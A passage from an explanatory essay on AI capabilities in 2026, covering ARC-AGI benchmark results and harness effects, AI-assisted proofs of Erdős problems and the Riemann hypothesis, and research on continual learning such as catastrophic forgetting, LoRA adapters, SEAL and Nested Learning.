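Ahn and colleagues gave 75 of the original training puzzles to 260 people, who had up to three attempts at each. Average accuracy was about 90 per cent among the 40 people who were supervised and about 80 per cent among the 220 who took part online. The online figure leaves out participants who solved ten puzzles or fewer. People became slightly less accurate as they went on, so practice during the study does not explain their success.

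### Three editions of ARC

The ARC Prize Foundation has released two more editions as models caught up with the earlier ones. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is by playing.

| Edition | Best score around launch | Later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 | 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, at $0.52 a task | About 80–90% on 75 training puzzles |
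| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Under 5% | 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 | At least two people solved every puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 | People can complete every game |

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow until reasoning models arrived. GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent in 2024, and that December a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with far more computation. Cost still made a large difference on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. ARC Prize reports that the best entry in that year's competition, which limits computing power, reached 24 per cent at $0.20 a task.

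ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to Chollet's definition because its score depends on how many actions a player needs, which is a measure of experience. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. It expected models to still need more actions than people even when they solved a game, but its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found otherwise. In its more favourable setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average.

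### What a harness can change

The harness around a model determines how much of its earlier reasoning and messages the model can use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why the model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the public games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on these games, since many people who can play them take more actions than the baseline or don't finish.

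ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own tools for retaining reasoning and summarising long records.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
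| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

ARC Prize's human testers cost about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Astra's score mostly rises with reasoning effort in the Standard harness but hardly changes with it in the adapter. In the Standard harness, Astra probably spends much of the extra reasoning recovering what it had already worked out, as OpenAI observed with GPT-5.6 Sol. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, forgetting was an obstacle that hid a competence. OpenAI identified this obstacle in July, and Astra's performance recovered when ARC Prize removed it.

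Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the leaderboard. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these figures come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, which is still an eightfold increase. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a near-perfect score for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16 per cent on the leaderboard. This is a vendor's unverified claim about its own product, and designers can adapt a harness to games they have already seen.

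The adapter score is more relevant to a company that wants to use Astra, because the company will use it with its memory tools. But ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing developers, and thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize also can't read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it has less evidence about how the model plays.

Astra's notes in the Standard harness are readable and bear on the dispute about world models. It invented a shorthand for each game. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction the player is facing. Other notes list the controls or a planned series of moves. In a third harness that let Astra run code, it wrote programs to find routes, predict the movements of patrols and compare its predictions with what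 happened. These notes and programs fit quite well with the persistent record Marcus wants, which a system can consult and update. They are outside the network, but Astra created them itself for games it had to learn by acting, whereas programmers wrote the rules for Stockfish.

ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It considers Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation, but the games are small, their goals are fixed and the same action always has the same effect. Many human skills have none of these simplifications.

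### Practice on similar puzzles

Counting actions measures a model's experience within a game. Chollet's formula also includes practice on similar games before the test in the denominator, and outsiders don't know how much of that practice Astra had. A developer can study the 25 public games and generate thousands more. If OpenAI did this, Astra's score would still reflect real skill at unfamiliar games of this sort, but it would be weaker evidence of how efficiently Astra learns.

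There are good reasons to suspect that models had some practice on the earlier editions. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview of o3 on 75 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. GPT-5.2 also lost accuracy when Beger and colleagues replaced the usual digits with symbols. Models have also passed 60 per cent sooner on each new edition, taking more than five years on ARC-AGI-1, less than one year on ARC-AGI-2 and about six months on ARC-AGI-3. This could mean that models are getting better at learning, or that developers now start preparing models for ARC as soon as a new edition appears.

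Practice is unlikely to explain everything. ARC Prize kept the scored games off the public site, so Astra had to discover their particular rules during the test. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel to a popular one, so the model probably already knew much of what it needed.

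The experiments on artificial tasks suggest how both explanations could be true. Networks that practised combining parts in many small invented languages were then able to learn a new one from a few examples. Practice on many games could similarly teach exploration and note-taking, skills that would carry over to any game with similar demands. Testers would have to change the type of task without warning to find out how far such skills extend, because developers could train models for any format announced in advance.

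### Problems from Paul Erdős's list

Testers who use unsolved problems needn't worry that the solutions were in the training data, but the answers are hard to check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) deals with this by requiring proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them as the most difficult and interesting ones still open in August 2026. One concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in such a set of $n$ numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$.

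Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had a computer algebra system and a large offline collection of mathematics papers, but no internet access. GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and other variations. These don't count towards the official score of 2 out of 68, but they show whether the successes were lucky.

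| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sets with different totals) | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126, the two from the official run, on every attempt. It made 172 attempts at problems outside the table and solved none. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

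The official score probably understates how often Astra can find a solution, because Astra also has to write the solution in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026, the prose proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in a single release from OpenAI. None of the tested models had training data recent enough to include any of these solutions.

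Astra's failures also do not show that it lacks something people have, because mathematicians had not solved these problems either. A score of 3 per cent is low only compared with a perfect score.

### OpenAI's proofs and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give the success rate, because OpenAI published only results it considered significant and a family may cover more than one problem. OpenAI has not published the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would show what kinds of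 problem it fails on.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised another 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expected errors, possibly serious ones, among those without a Lean proof.

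Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but somebody still has to check that the statement is the right one. The accompanying paper may also contain a different argument from the code. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written proof did not match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more major results and released the proofs of two. It withheld the third proof, 1,147 pages on the Yang–Mills theory in physics, while a committee decided whether it was correct.

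The best-verified of the famous results also had the largest known human contribution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But in early December, the mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understood the proof.

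### New proofs from known techniques

A proof can be new even if all its techniques are old. Someone who combines a theorem from one field with a method from another may answer a question that specialists in both fields had failed to answer. The Riemann proof seems to be new in this way. Mathematicians solved an analogous problem about function fields long ago, but their argument relies on an ingredient that is hard to find for whole numbers. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) relays Alpöge's account that Claude replaced that ingredient with a long chain of "theta lifts". Theta lifts are an existing tool, and the new idea was to use them here.

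A sceptic could credit such proofs to the recombination of existing mathematics. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that the mathematician Ana Caraiani called the Riemann proof largely a victory of human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built. Alpöge also chose the approach, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). A sceptic could add that an AI system may try thousands of bad arguments and let Lean reject them. Part of the credit would then belong to the checker, an explicit symbolic program of the kind Marcus recommends.

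On a more generous reading, mathematicians also work mainly with tools that others made. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a mathematician who credited an OpenAI model with "original ingenious ideas" when it disproved Erdős's conjecture in May. Blind trial and error is also a poor explanation for Astra's results, since the number of possible arguments is enormous and Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, once for $47.

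The two readings agree more than they seem to, because a model that solves an open problem by combining known techniques in a new way has shown a capacity that critics said LLMs lack. A critic who dismisses these proofs as mere recombination therefore can't also hold that LLMs cannot recombine, but can still say that they do it unreliably or only in mathematics. The Erdős runs are better evidence of this capacity than the Riemann proof because nobody steered the model while it worked, although the problems are less famous.

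### Research without an answer to check

Mathematics suits current models unusually well because a problem usually comes with a precise statement and a computer can check the proof, whereas much research has neither. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

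Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. The judges were well placed to find mistakes, but they also had a stake in their own answers. Still, the agents completed the engineering, where a program either runs or doesn't, and failed where experts had to judge whether the work answered the question well.

A case from mathematics supports the same conclusion. In December, outside researchers noticed that one of OpenAI's published proofs also solves a computer science problem harder than the one the model was given, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, a Ukrainian summary of a New Scientist report. The model produced the proof, but people recognised its importance. However, several mathematicians suspect that the model itself came up with some of the questions in the October release, because they are so specific or contradict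 what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

### Which claims about interpolation survive

Models that solve open problems are not retrieving stored answers, because no answers existed. Close resemblance to a single training case can't explain these successes either. If Astra's training data did include a semantic duplicate of one of Erdős's problems, it must have been hard to see that the text applied, since mathematicians had access to much the same literature and had not solved the problem. In that case, the achievement was seeing that it applied.

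Models rely on techniques from their training data, but interpolation in this broad sense is no more a weakness than a pupil's use of a textbook formula. A narrower but still serious claim is that models generalise well where developers can generate unlimited practice with automatic checks, and much less well elsewhere. Olympiad problems, grid puzzles, small games and formal proofs all allow such practice. The two research cases fit this claim but are far too few to confirm it. A proper test would need many unfamiliar tasks that only people can judge, set by outsiders who keep the type of task secret until the models have finished.

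## Learning after training

GPT-6 Astra's weights did not change when it solved one of Erdős's problems. A mathematician who had spent three days on such a problem would know a little more when starting the next one, but a model in use starts again with the same weights and whatever text is in its prompt. The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge because the network stores both in the same weights.

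### How a network forgets

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Its output is

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

and both weights start at zero. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right output is 2. Both inputs are 1, so training raises both weights equally and stops when they reach (1, 1). In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right output is 0. The network first answers 1, so training lowers $w_1$ to 0. It leaves $w_2$ alone because the second input is 0. With weights of (0, 1), the network gets task B right but now answers 1 on task A instead of 2.

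The network can do both tasks, since weights of (0, 2) give the right output for each. But raising $w_2$ does not reduce the error on task B, and the network is no longer trained on task A. A smaller change to the weights would not have helped, because (0, 1) is already the solution of task B closest to the old weights.

Replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones, repairs the damage. When task A returns, the output is too low by 1, so training adds 0.5 to each weight. Training on task B then moves $w_1$ back to 0 but leaves the increase in $w_2$.

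| Round of replay | Weights after task A | Weights after task B | Output on task A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0.25, 1.75) | (0, 1.75) | 1.75 |
| 3 | (0.125, 1.875) | (0, 1.875) | 1.875 |

The remaining error halves with each round and is below 0.001 after ten. But replay requires the old examples. A firm that adapts somebody else's LLM seldom has the original training text, and it could hardly list every ability it wants to protect.

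In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported that a small network taught sums that involved adding 1 rapidly forgot them when it was then taught sums that involved adding 2. People forget more gradually. A common explanation, given in *Transformer*, is that the brain divides the work. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly, more like an artificial network.

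Continual training has a second problem, called loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning new tasks after it has learned many. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in Nature in 2024 by training networks on long series of tasks, each of which required telling two kinds of picture apart. The networks learned the early tasks well, but eventually learned new ones no better than a much simpler network would. The networks kept their ability to learn if the training algorithm continually reset a small share of little-used units to random values. Replay does not address this problem, because it protects what a network already knows.

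### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Training an LLM on a new task can lower its scores on others. Two studies from 2025 found that the damage depends heavily on whose answers the model learns from. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce answers that a person or another model wrote in advance, while on-policy reinforcement learning trains it on answers it has just written.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, trying dozens of settings for each. As reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task, scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only when the model lost some of its old abilities, and in mathematics those losses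 were sharp even when the gains were small. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

The likely reason is that most tasks have many correct answers, some of them closer than others to what the model already does. Suppose a network sees a handwritten 4 and any even digit counts as correct. Before training, it answers "4" 60 per cent of the time, "2" 20 per cent and "7" 20 per cent. Reinforcement learning strengthens the even answers that the network already gives, so it tends towards 75 per cent "4" and 25 per cent "2". A supervisor might instead have labelled all such pictures "2", which is equally correct but a much bigger change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities $q$ are from the old ones $p$:

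$$\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The divergence is 0.22 for the first outcome and 1.61 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a divergence of this kind, measured only on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets about everything else. Their best predictor, which compares the two sets of probabilities in the opposite order, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small network that sorted digits into odd and even, and 71 per cent in LLMs. In the small network, the size of the change in the weights accounted for at most 58 per cent. Size was also a poor predictor in the two-weight network, where the smallest possible change spoiled task A.

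The benefit seems to come more from the data than from the algorithm. For the digits, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's original answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found that supervised training also caused much less forgetting in an LLM if the LLM wrote new training answers before each pass through the data. Writing them only once, at the start, was not enough.

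These experiments are encouraging, but in each one the model learned a single new task, whereas an employee learns hundreds in succession. Shenfeld and colleagues say that nobody knows whether the relationship holds for the largest models, or why a larger divergence does more damage. Reinforcement learning also needs an occasional success to reward, so it can't teach an LLM that one particular supplier bills twice, a fact the model is unlikely to guess.

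### What the critics find missing

The best-known statement of the complaint is an essay that Patel (2025) published in June, after spending over a hundred hours building LLM tools for his podcast. He rates the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He objects that they stay at five, while his human editors have become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience likes.

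Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. Each student makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake, and the teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student to read. No set of notes, however good, would produce a saxophonist. The example is a little unfair, since playing an instrument is a physical skill and LLMs mostly work with text. His account of writing essays with an LLM is more relevant. The model's first few paragraphs are bad, and its suggestions improve after he rewrites them, but the improvement is lost when the session ends.

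Patel also doubts that summaries can preserve such learning. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, summarises a long session so that it can continue. He reports that it often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any office job as easily as a person does.

In a later essay, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel discusses the reinforcement-learning environments in which developers teach models to use a browser or Excel. He argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. But the practice could still be useful to models that learn on the job. People who have been to school learn a job faster, and prior practice may be what makes learning on the job possible, just as it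 made quick learning possible in Lake and Baroni's small network.

Sutton objects that an LLM doesn't adjust when something unexpected happens. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, agree that deployed models learn "essentially nothing". In their view, engineers do the learning instead, by collecting the data, choosing what to reward and rebuilding the model when it no longer suits its surroundings. They argue that a bigger training set cannot fix this because real life keeps producing rare cases and keeps changing.

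Dupoux and colleagues propose combining a system that learns by observing with one that learns by acting, under a controller that selects what to attend to and which kind of learning to use. A toddler with a new toy switches between ways of learning on her own when she shakes it, watches another child or asks an adult. They offer the design as a roadmap, so it is a hypothesis about what would work. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, they would evolve the controller over millions of simulated lifetimes.

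*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human intelligence into ten abilities, following a standard theory in psychology, and gives each a weight of 10 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent in total and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, the only ability on which GPT-5 did so. The memory test includes tasks such as recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday, or formatting a balance sheet to the standard the user explained earlier in the week.

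Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Marcus, describe long prompts and retrieval from databases as "contortions" that disguise the lack of memory. Their score of zero therefore applies more to the model than to the products built around it. Another of their test questions involves recalling a grocery list, which any program that saves notes could do.

### Prompts, notes and adapters

Many researchers think such substitutes may be enough. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Both have a commercial interest in the answer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has no such direct interest, thinks LLMs would transform the world even if they never acquired continual learning.

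The simplest substitute is a long prompt. Several companies offer models that can take in 1 to 2 million tokens, and 2 million is about 25 novels. But a bookkeeper who reads and writes 20,000 tokens a day would go through 2.5 million in six months, or about 125 working days, which is more than these models can take in. Hendrycks and colleagues add that long prompts are expensive and can overload a model's attention.

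A harness can instead keep notes in a database and retrieve the relevant ones for each prompt. Claude's memory of its users works this way. Storage is practically unlimited, but a note helps the model only if somebody thought to write it and the software finds it.

A third option does change what the network computes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each large matrix of weights $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

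$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they contain only 65,536. Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way. Each customer can have a separate adapter, so what the model learns from one firm's data doesn't affect the model its competitors use. *Transformer* compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a manual on another subject.

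Finally, developers can retrain the whole model often. They can do this without starting from scratch by continuing to train the existing model with some old data mixed in, a form of replay.

| Method | Capacity | Cost | Does a skill last? | What happens to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | Up to about 2 million tokens | The model processes the text again for each new session | Only while the text stays in the prompt | A user can see and correct them |
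| Summary of past sessions | Much more experience per token | Low | Only the part that the summary puts into words | An omission carries over into later summaries |
| Notes with retrieval | Almost unlimited storage, but few notes per prompt | Low | Facts last, while skill depends on finding the right notes | A wrong note misleads until somebody deletes it |
| Adapter | Small changes | One short training run and little storage | Yes | The owner can remove the adapter, but can't easily correct one item |
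| Retraining the model | Largest | High | Yes, if old abilities survive | They reach every user of the new version |

Errors are easier to correct in text than in weights. A manager can open a file of notes and delete the false one, but nobody can do that with an error spread across a few thousand weights that all changed slightly. If a model learned from every conversation, users could also teach it to be abusive. At Davos in 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out that developers test a model for safety before they release it, and those tests may no longer be valid once the model has changed.

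Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied differently in a comment on Patel's June essay. He thinks people learn a job mainly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is what reinforcement learning does. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he considers these differences of degree. He guesses that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would already solve Patel's podcast problems, but that no one sells it as an easy-to-use feature. Another commenter, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, expects developers to train models further every week, and later every day, until this amounts to continual learning. He gives a 50% chance that this will happen by the end of 2028.

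Greenblatt's claim about the podcast is easy to test by giving a model a few hundred of Patel's corrections. If the model became as good as his editors, the missing piece would be a product. If it didn't, the real obstacle would seem to be that models learn less than people from each example, as Sutskever also suspects.

### Models that write their own lessons

Somebody has to prepare the examples for any fine-tuning. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tried to hand this job to the model, with a method they call SEAL. To learn the contents of a passage, it goes through these steps:

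1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
2. A program trains an adapter on that list.
3. The adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program repeats this with several different lists and finds the one that led to the best answers.
5. It trains the original model to write more lists like that one.

After two rounds with 50 passages each, Zweiger and colleagues tested the method on new passages, using a version of Qwen with 7 billion weights. They taught the model either one passage at a time or 200 together.

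| Training material | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's list | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passage achieved almost nothing, so rewriting the material before training matters a great deal. A small model also learned to write better training material for itself than GPT-4.1 wrote for it. But the model could reliably answer the questions with the passage in its prompt, so for facts like these, storing a copy of the passage would work much better than changing the weights.

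When Zweiger and colleagues taught SEAL one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that checks each proposed change for forgetting before accepting it. SEAL is also slow to train. Evaluating each list takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the program has to train and test a model each time. Evaluating five lists for each of 50 passages in each of two rounds would take about four to six hours if done one list at a time. The reward also depends on having questions with known answers, which everyday work doesn't provide.

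A second experiment applied SEAL to test-time training, in which a program briefly trains a model on the problem it is about to attempt. For an ARC puzzle, the program makes extra solved examples by rotating or reflecting the given grids, trains an adapter on the enlarged set, and then runs the adapted model on the test grid. With SEAL, the model chose the transformations and the training settings. A version of Llama with 1 billion weights solved none of the selected puzzles from the prompt alone. It succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts when it chose the settings without practice, and in 72.5 per cent after SEAL had trained it to choose them.

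This result comes from only eight puzzles with five attempts each, so 72.5 per cent means 29 successes out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues also chose puzzles that they knew from earlier work the model could solve under the best settings. Still, weight changes clearly helped where examples in the prompt did not. In test-time training, the program normally discards these changes after each problem, so the result shows that a model can adapt quickly but not whether it can accumulate what it learns.

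### Memory at several speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes building lasting memory into the network itself. In a transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the layers that hold most of the model's knowledge never change after training. The proposed design adds blocks that update at rates in between. One block might change every few hundred tokens and another every few hundred thousand. The fast blocks adapt and forget quickly, while the slow ones preserve older material that the network can use to partly recover what the fast ones have lost.

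To test the idea on existing models, the researchers converted two versions of Llama 3, the larger with 8 billion weights, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then sorted texts into categories that arrived in stages, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. The converted models did better than the unconverted Llama models, which used only their prompts. They also did better than a method that protects the weights most important to old tasks and one that relies on a separate learning program.

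Behrouz and colleagues also trained Hope, a complete new design that replaces attention with a self-modifying memory. They tested Hope, a version of Hope that keeps attention, and an ordinary transformer on finding items hidden in texts of about 16,000 tokens.

| Task | Transformer | Hope with attention | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a pass key | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Find a number | 94.2% | 94.4% | 78.2% |
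| Find the right item among several similar ones | 61.4% | 60.8% | 14.8% |

Without attention, Hope did far worse on the hardest of these tasks, probably because it has to compress what it reads, while attention gives a model access to the exact words. Work such as bookkeeping requires both an understanding of the business and exact details such as invoice numbers, so learned memory seems more likely to supplement exact records than to replace them.

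The tests measured sorting and recall, not whether a model gets better at real work. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". People still supply the data in neat portions and decide what the network should learn from them. Behrouz himself doubted that the method would be enough. Google had earlier published a related design, Titans, in which a small memory module changes its weights when the input is surprising. This addresses Sutton's complaint on a small scale, but the main model stays unchanged.

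### Measuring improvement over time

A test of continual learning needs a series of tasks and at least two measurements. If $a_{t,i}$ is the accuracy on task $i$ after the system has worked through the first $t$ tasks, then

$$\text{gain on task } i = a_{i-1,\,i} - a_{0,\,i} \qquad \text{forgetting of task } i = a_{i,\,i} - a_{T,\,i}$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks in the series. Suppose an agent processes invoices from five suppliers in turn. A fresh copy gets 60 per cent of the fifth supplier's invoices right, but a copy that has dealt with the other four gets 75 per cent right from the start, a gain of 15 points. If its accuracy on the first supplier was 90 per cent when it finished with that supplier and is 80 per cent at the end, it has forgotten 10 points' worth.

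Tests of memory measure something narrower than learning. *AMA-Bench* (2026) evaluates how well agents remember over long tasks. Agents need memory to learn from their work, but an agent could recall every step of last month's work and do this month's no better. Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3 clearly improved its play, although within a single game. To find out whether it learns across games, testers would have to let it keep its notes from one game to the next and compare it with a copy that starts each game without notes.

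Products with memory need the same comparison. An agent may do better in June than in January because its model was updated or because its user learned to give clearer instructions. A firm could run two copies of the same version on the same work, erase one copy's notes every evening, and have somebody judge the results without knowing which is which. Patel's experience with his podcast had no such control, so it is weak evidence about how much memory helps in general, though it is good evidence that current tools can disappoint a persistent user.

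Douglas's forecast for 2026 also specified no test, so nobody can score it cleanly, but the evidence is against a strong reading of it. In March, Dupoux and colleagues still described deployed models as learning nothing. In September, Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 scores still depended on software that preserved its earlier reasoning, so what it had learned evidently wasn't in its weights. Anthropic or another company may have made unpublished progress. Patel had predicted that companies would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that human-level continual learning would take another five to ten years. The second prediction looks more likely to be right than Douglas's forecast.

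### What notes can replace

An LLM in ordinary use, without its harness, does not learn anything lasting. This is partly because developers choose, for good reasons, to keep its weights fixed. When researchers let the weights change, models learn only weakly. They pick up new facts and categories less reliably than they read them from a prompt, and they forget some of the earlier ones as more are added.

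Text supplied to a model can already replace continual learning for facts and explicit instructions. It can hold more than a person can remember, adding to it doesn't change what the model already knows, and people can correct it. Critics are right that humans don't learn this way, but the difference doesn't matter to a firm that wants its assistant to know which supplier bills twice.

Skills that nobody can put into words are harder to preserve in notes, and Patel is probably right that a summary will not capture them. But notes can also include examples. In the case Patel describes, the model's suggestions improved after he rewrote a few paragraphs, mostly showing his taste rather than explaining it. A harness could save those paragraphs word for word and put them into the next session's prompt. If the suggestions then started out as good as they had been at the end of the previous session,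 the text would have preserved a skill that neither he nor the model had described. This would not show whether the model would keep improving with a thousand such examples, as his editors did. Testing that would take an editor a few months.
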